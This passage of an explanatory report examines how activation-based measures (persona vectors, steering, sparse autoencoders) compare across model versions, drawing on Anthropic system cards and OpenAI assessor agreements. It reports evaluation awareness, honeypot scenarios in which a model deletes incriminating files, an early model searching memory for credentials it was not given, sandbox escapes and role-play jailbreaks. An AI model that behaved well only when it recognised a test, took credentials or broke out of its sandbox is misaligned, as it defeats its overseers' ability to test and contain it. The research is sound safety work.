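Across nine models, the internal slopes ranged only from 1.38 to 1.77, but the behavioural ones ranged from 0.52 to 1.53. Llama 3B Instruct, the base version of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B Instruct had almost identical internal slopes (1.63, 1.63 and 1.65). Their behavioural slopes were 0.85, 1.00 and 1.41.

The internal measure still ranked the models fairly well, but it hid most of the difference between them. The correlation between the two sets of slopes, calculated from the published values, is about 0.91. Some of the mismatch comes from the method, since the researchers found with synthetic data that the probe itself inflates the internal slopes. The slopes also describe how traits go together, not how much of a trait a model shows, so they are indirect evidence about sycophancy scores.

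### The Assistant Axis in three models

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, excluding answers that a judge found out of character, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions along which the roles differ.

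The first component looked much the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the model's default assistant. To compare models without mapping their coordinates onto each other, the researchers correlated the roles' positions along the component and found a correlation above 0.92 for every pair.

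Agreement declined after the first component. On the second, Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs. These results are good evidence that the models share one dimension of character, and much weaker evidence that they share the others.

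The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. One end of the axis is the assistant in every model, but the other end differs between models. When steered away from the assistant end, Qwen tended to claim a human life, with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman ones.

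Lu and colleagues also measured how position on the axis relates to harmful behaviour. They had a model play a role for one turn, then asked it a harmful question, using 2,750 first turns and 440 questions. The first turn's projection onto the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained 15% to 27% of the variance. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

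Positions on the three models' axes can't be ranked together. Raw projections depend on each model's units, and percentiles fix only part of the problem. A response at the tenth percentile is equally unusual for Qwen and for Gemma, but one model may be giving a made-up biography while the other speaks as a gavel, and the risk of a harmful answer may differ. The order of situations within each model is easier to compare. In all three models, therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI drifted further from the assistant persona than coding or writing did. To say that Qwen drifted further than Llama, one would need to know how positions relate to behaviour in each model.

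Some uses don't need a common scale. To limit drift, the researchers kept projections from falling below a threshold taken from each model's own distribution. This reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on four capability benchmarks.

### Predicting where steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether an internal measurement can predict the steering effect before anyone steers. The method applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to the activation at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The layer's score is the share of prompts for which the correct next word ranks first.

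Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible classes of answer. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, a concept's highest score across layers predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For example, a concept about continents scored 0.70, and steering in Llama-8B raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

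Scores from Gemma-2-2B also predicted steering effects in other models, with rank correlations of 0.85 for Qwen-7B and 0.88 for Llama-8B. A developer could therefore use a small model to screen concepts for a larger one.

This method ranks concepts within a model, but comparing releases requires ranking models on one concept. It also requires a single correct next word, which sycophancy doesn't have. Even among single-word tasks, the prediction depended on the tasks having matched designs. Across a mixed set that included arithmetic, geography and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

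### When training separates the score from the behaviour

A relationship between score and behaviour that holds before an update may not hold after it. In a small student project, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions in which the user had already stated the wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty of up to 1 for deferring to the user, as rated by a judge. In the original model, adding the sycophancy vector at a strength of 2 raised the judged sycophancy from 4 to 90.

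After training, the judge's ratings of deference on 200 new questions fell by 4.4 points in one run and 7.5 in another, while the projection rose by 0.29 and 0.22, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. If a higher projection normally goes with more deference, the intercept must have dropped. A developer relying on the old calibration would have reported a slight increase in sycophancy.

The original model gave almost the same projections when it read the new answers, so most of the rise came from the answers themselves. The vector represented sycophancy in general, including flattery, but the judge rated only deference to the user's stated belief. The trained model may have become less deferential without becoming less pleasant.

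In a further run that added the projection to the penalty, the projection fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but the judge's ratings did not change significantly. These results come from one model and one trait, and the first effect is small. They are still a reason to recalibrate after any training that rewards low scores on either measure.

### How to calibrate two versions

A calibration estimates each model's line from behaviour and then tests whether the lines coincide. It could proceed as follows:

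1. Choose one set of prompts for both models and keep some of them for testing.
2. Induce several levels of the trait in each model, for example with system prompts asking for no flattery, a little, or a lot.
3. Record the projection for every answer and have a judge rate the answer without knowing which model wrote it.
4. Fit the two models together, with $G = 0$ for the old version and $G = 1$ for the new one:

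$$\tau = a + bz + G(\delta_a + \delta_b z) + e.$$

5. Check the predictions on the prompts that were kept aside, and on a level of the trait induced in another way, such as fine-tuning.

The slopes are equal if $\delta_b = 0$, and the intercepts are equal if $\delta_a = 0$. Going from A to B in the example, $\delta_a$ is 20 and $\delta_b$ is −10. A small test could miss a real difference, so the developer should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, say 5 points. The confidence interval for the gap should then stay within that limit over the range of projections that matters. A straight line fails near the ends of the scale (A's line would predict a rating of 115 at a projection of 7), so an S-shaped curve is safer when the levels are far apart.

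The last step matters because a curve fitted to prompted flattery may not describe flattery that the model learned in training. Directions can also change with the persona a model adopts, which is another reason to vary how the trait is induced.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, carried out part of such a procedure on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They compared persona scores with the graded trait levels requested in system prompts, not with the levels a judge found in the answers. They then used the persona scores as the standard in a user study and concluded that people misjudged their chatbots on 11 of 15 traits. Without ratings of what the chatbots wrote, the errors could be in the scores rather than in people's judgements.

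The judge's scores also have to be comparable across models. *PERSONA* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.91 between a language-model judge and three human experts. But correlation isn't affected by a constant bias, so a judge that gives one model's style an extra 10 points could still correlate well with humans while producing a false $\delta_a$ of 10. Human ratings of a sample of answers from each model would expose this. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, gpt-oss-20b was both a subject and the judge, so the researchers compared its scores with another judge's on answers from a third model.

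The wording of the extraction prompts is another source of error. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) warns that scores for evaluation awareness, which researchers have compared across models and plotted against model size, may partly reflect the prompts' wording. Repeating the calibration with several sets of extraction prompts would show how much the wording alone moves the lines. The analysis also has to treat answers to the same prompt as related. When *The Score Is Not the Structure* treated pairs of languages, rather than individual languages, as the independent units, a null result became significant (p = 0.0006).

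If the lines differ, the developer can still use them to convert each projection into a predicted rating and compare the ratings. In the example, a projection of 1 becomes a rating of 25 for A and 35 for B. If only the intercepts differ, adding a single constant is enough to correct for the difference. A constant can also matter within one model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that shifting a 1.7-billion-parameter model's preference between verdicts by a fixed amount raised its accuracy on test questions from 52.5% to 70.9%.

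### What the internal score could still add

Once the developer has used the judge to rate both versions at every level of the trait, the ratings already show which version has the higher average level of sycophancy on the test prompts. The projection adds nothing to that comparison.

After calibrating a projection on only a few thousand rated answers from one version of a model, a developer could use it to monitor every conversation with that version, since computing it takes one dot product on activations that the model already produces. The next version needs a new calibration, so the projection doesn't save work when comparing the two.

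The projection can also contain information that the answer doesn't. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a probe recovered the correct verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. Overall, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%. These figures imply that, across about 1,200 questions, the probe corrected about 52 of the model's errors but got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, a small net gain.

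Disagreement between projection and behaviour can also be useful. If a new version's answers look less sycophantic but its projections are higher than the old line predicts, the developer has a reason to test that version on other prompts. The student project shows that such a gap can have a harmless explanation, so the gap alone does not show that the model has a problem.

The internal score would be most valuable for a trait that a model has but doesn't show during testing. Ordinary calibration can't validate this use, because the judge's ratings are based on answers that don't show the trait. Researchers would need to test the score on models in which they had planted a hidden trait, so that they knew its true level without relying on the answers.

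## Internal comparisons in developers' release reports

Ordinary testing can miss evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave worse in real use, even if it never mentions the test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in the model's activations and compared two stages of its training. The results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release. As far as Anthropic knew, this was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

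### What grew during Sonnet 4.5's training

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about equally well. Anthropic then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same sets of prompts and looked for the autoencoder features whose average activation per token had changed most.

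The two snapshots are the easiest kind to compare, because they come from one training run and the same fixed dictionary is applied to both. But a stable reconstruction error doesn't show that every feature kept its meaning, since a few features could change meaning without much effect on the average error.

Features related to fake or fictional content were among those that grew most on tests of misbehaviour. The one labelled "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four test sets and in the top five on the others. Features for machine-generated text, fictional entities and discussions of AI safety also grew. One set consisted of honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic measured features only on the prompts in this set, so the growth could not have come from the model's remarks about being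 in a test. Features hardly changed on randomly chosen pretraining documents.

The comparison also found that several features for factual explanation grew on a set of sycophancy prompts, and behavioural tests showed that the model had become less sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain the facts instead of agreeing with the user. That is plausible, but a rise in explanation features does not measure sycophancy, because a model can explain more and still flatter the user.

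For a comparison with the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic used the models' outputs instead of their activations. Its method adds the difference between the two models' logits to those of the new model:

$$o_{\text{amplified}} = o_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{new}} - o_{\text{old}}).$$

If the logit for the word "test" is 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, the amplified logit is 4 at $\alpha = 1$. The two models' residual streams don't need to share coordinates, because the method only compares logits for the same tokens. The amplified model said the honeypots were tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer.

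### Steering against evaluation awareness

To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from it with 14 vectors, one at a time. Four were the features that had grown. Six more were features Anthropic found in other ways, for example by checking which were active when the model mentioned a test. Each of the last four was the difference between the activations on two short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

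Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the test in more than 80% of the 100 honeypots and never misbehaved. All 14 steering vectors reduced these mentions, but only some caused misbehaviour, in at most 8% to 9% of the honeypots. The misbehaviour rate rose to a few percent on a set of research-sabotage scenarios and stayed at zero on a set about financial crime.

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the effect of the chosen features doesn't come from disturbance alone. The control is weaker for the vectors from pairs of prompts, because the random features did not match their lengths. Anthropic scaled the features to a fixed multiple of the residual norm but multiplied the prompt vectors by a constant, so the lengths of the prompt vectors varied.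 Anthropic also tuned the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effects that did not seriously degrade the text.

Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more often on the honeypots than Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11%). Nobody knows how much of Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness remained under steering. If none did, the comparison would be a strict test of Sonnet 4.5, because Sonnet 4 may have recognized some of the tests and behaved better as a result.

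Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot. Steering affected this snapshot more, and its misbehaviour rate on the honeypots sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways that don't depend on evaluation awareness. This may be right, but the vectors may also have fitted the earlier snapshot better, or the same steering strength may have disturbed it more. Anthropic does not state whether it re-extracted the prompt vectors for that snapshot.

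### Which vector reveals behaviour in deployment

Estimates of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it took the honeypots for real situations range from 0% to 9%, depending on which of the 14 vectors is used. There is no measurement of the true rate to check them against. A drop in mentions of the test can't show which estimate is right, because steering with any of the vectors produced one.

Using the highest rate would be cautious, but the vector that produces it may be the one that most impairs the model's judgement. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic thinks steering may have simply degraded the model's reasoning. It also can't rule out that some vectors combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, although the prompts used to create them don't mention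 good or bad conduct. If they do combine the two, steering would directly make the model less ethical, whether or not it still recognized the test.

Outside researchers have raised the related objection that steering might make the model less likely to mention tests without affecting whether it recognises them. A vector that eliminated every mention could then still give a misleadingly low misbehaviour rate.

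Critics have also criticized the choice of test. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the honeypots, so the model may have learned to behave well specifically in that kind of scenario. Anthropic did not train its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, on such scenarios. Steering still reduced that model's mentions of testing but had little effect on its misbehaviour. The change in training may explain the difference from Sonnet 4.5, but the set of vectors had also changed.

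Researchers could choose a vector with more confidence if they knew the right answer in advance. Some have trained models to behave one way in tests and another way in deployment, then used steering to bring out the deployment behaviour on test prompts. This shows that steering can reveal a planted difference. A difference that arises in ordinary training may be represented in a more complicated way, so the best vector for the planted case may not be the best one for Claude.

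Anthropic also checked whether its four features predicted behaviour when nobody steered the model. It collected 1,000 answers to the honeypots from the earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. The growth of these features during training therefore can't be used to predict how much misbehaviour would change.

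### Persona and emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was using persona vectors on its production models by April 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It also used emotion vectors, which it extracts from activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion. In a separate 2026 study of these vectors, Anthropic had a model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, ranging from appealing to repugnant. The vectors' activations strongly predicted the model's preferences, and steering with a vector while the model read an option changed its preference for that option. These results validate the vectors within one model but don't provide a scale for comparing models.

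The table sets out the main internal comparisons in the two cards.

| Measure | Models compared | Directions | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, Sonnet 4.5 | Early and final snapshots of one run | Fixed | Average activation per token |
| Steering effect, Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier and final snapshots of one run | Re-extraction not stated for prompt vectors | Multiple of residual norm for features, raw length for prompt vectors |
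| Emotion and persona vectors, Mythos Preview | Pretrained base and final model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Emotion vectors, Mythos Preview | Several releases | Not stated | Difference from the model's own score on factual questions |

To compare the final model with the base model, Anthropic gave both the same partial transcripts of coding sessions. Most emotion vectors were about equally active in the two models, but persona vectors for traits such as caution and perfectionism were more active in the final model. This is consistent with the final model having learned to deliberate before acting.

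But Anthropic could not explain the changes in behaviour by such shifts in activation. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and the features with large effects were not clearly the ones whose activations had changed. This is the most direct evidence from a production model that checkpoints with equal scores can behave differently, even within one training run.

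The effect of a feature can also reverse as steering gets stronger. Anthropic studied a session in which an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not received. Subtracting a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced this behaviour, because the model then flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased misbehaviour and adding more reduced it. Two versions steered at the same strength could therefore show opposite effects merely because the effect reverses at a different strength in each.

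### Emotion scores across releases

To compare releases, Anthropic started with 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. It measured the emotion vectors' activations just before each answer and subtracted their activations on simple factual questions. It also measured these activations on messages from mildly distressed users.

In most of the models, questions about the model's own circumstances produced more sadness and less joy than factual questions, a pattern similar to that for user distress. In Mythos Preview, questions about its own circumstances produced clearly less sadness than distressed users did. Anthropic takes this to mean that the model represents its situation less negatively than earlier models did.

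The comparison is more careful than one between raw scores because it relies on contrasts within each model. Suppose an old model has sadness scores of 5 on factual questions, 8 on questions about itself and 8 on user distress, and a new one has 20, 21 and 26. The new model has the higher raw score on questions about itself, but that score is only 1 point above its factual baseline, while the old model's is 3 points above. On user distress, the new model is 6 points above its baseline and the old model is again 3 points above, so only the new model scores differently on the two kinds of prompt.

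This pattern could also arise because the new model reacts more strongly to distressed users, so Anthropic added demanding tasks as another reference. Mythos Preview's measured joy was about as high on questions about itself as on these tasks, while the other models' was notably lower, which supports the original interpretation.

The sizes of the contrasts are harder to compare, because each model has its own scale and factual questions may not be equally neutral for every model. The emotion scores of Mythos Preview's answers correlated at 0.18 to 0.46 with a judge's ratings of the expressed emotion, so they explained at most about a fifth of the variance in those ratings. Anthropic advises caution because the vectors respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user.

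### Evaluation awareness after Sonnet 4.5

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, 7.6% of Mythos Preview's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly without mentioning it. Unmentioned awareness appeared in 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own use of Mythos Preview for coding. This is a useful check because the measure should be low when people are doing real work.

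A difference-of-means probe for the same trait was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, so the measured amount of awareness in a single model depends on the instrument. The verbalizer was an earlier version of Mythos Preview, so a verbalizer built from the next model would be a different instrument.

Anthropic also changed its steering experiments between the Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview cards. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it used three new vectors, steered at all layers, and set the strength to a tenth of the average activation norm in the middle layer. Steering raised misbehaviour moderately, but the rates stayed below those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without steering. Because the vectors, layers, strengths and test scenarios all differ, readers can't tell from the two cards which model's good behaviour depends more on recognizing tests.

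In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's evaluation awareness as significant and not always verbalized, like that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also introduces more detailed measurements of it. These may well be better, but they can show a trend only if Anthropic also applies them to older models.

The prominent comparisons for the latest Claude release are behavioural. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic also put successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. The share of scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it fell from 39% for Mythos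 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Unlike the internal scores, these percentages have the same meaning for every model. However, the growing suspicion of tests makes it harder to predict the models' behaviour in real use from these percentages.

OpenAI has made comparable measurements across its own releases, but using text instead of activations. Its monitorability tests measure how well an observer can detect relevant behaviour from a model's written reasoning. The company added results from the full set of tests to the existing system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and published part of the data and code.

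### What outsiders can check

Without weights or activations, outsiders can test only what a model writes. These tests can be thorough. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. An outsider could also use the prompts published in the Sonnet 4.5 system card to extract the same kind of vector from an open model. That would test the method, but it wouldn't confirm any of the numbers reported for Claude.

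Outsiders also don't always know what kind of comparison a developer is making. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the architecture, training data or methods of Mythos 5. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a fixed direction from an earlier Claude model should still work in it. Even outside testers with early access may examine a different version from the one the public receives. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organization METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model.

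The assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 do cover internal measures, but only in general terms. The company signed agreements with four organizations, whose access can include model checkpoints, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for each:

| Assessor | Subject of the first assessment | Analysis of internals |
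|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Not mentioned |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Not mentioned |

Goodfire will analyse models during training, so its work could include comparing internal scores between checkpoints. The quoted terms don't commit Goodfire to doing this, or to comparing releases, and they don't specify directions or units. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

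Critics also doubt that the assessors will have enough access to check what OpenAI tells them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The intended audience for internal measures matters too. Goodfire will publish some findings but work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi likens to contract work.
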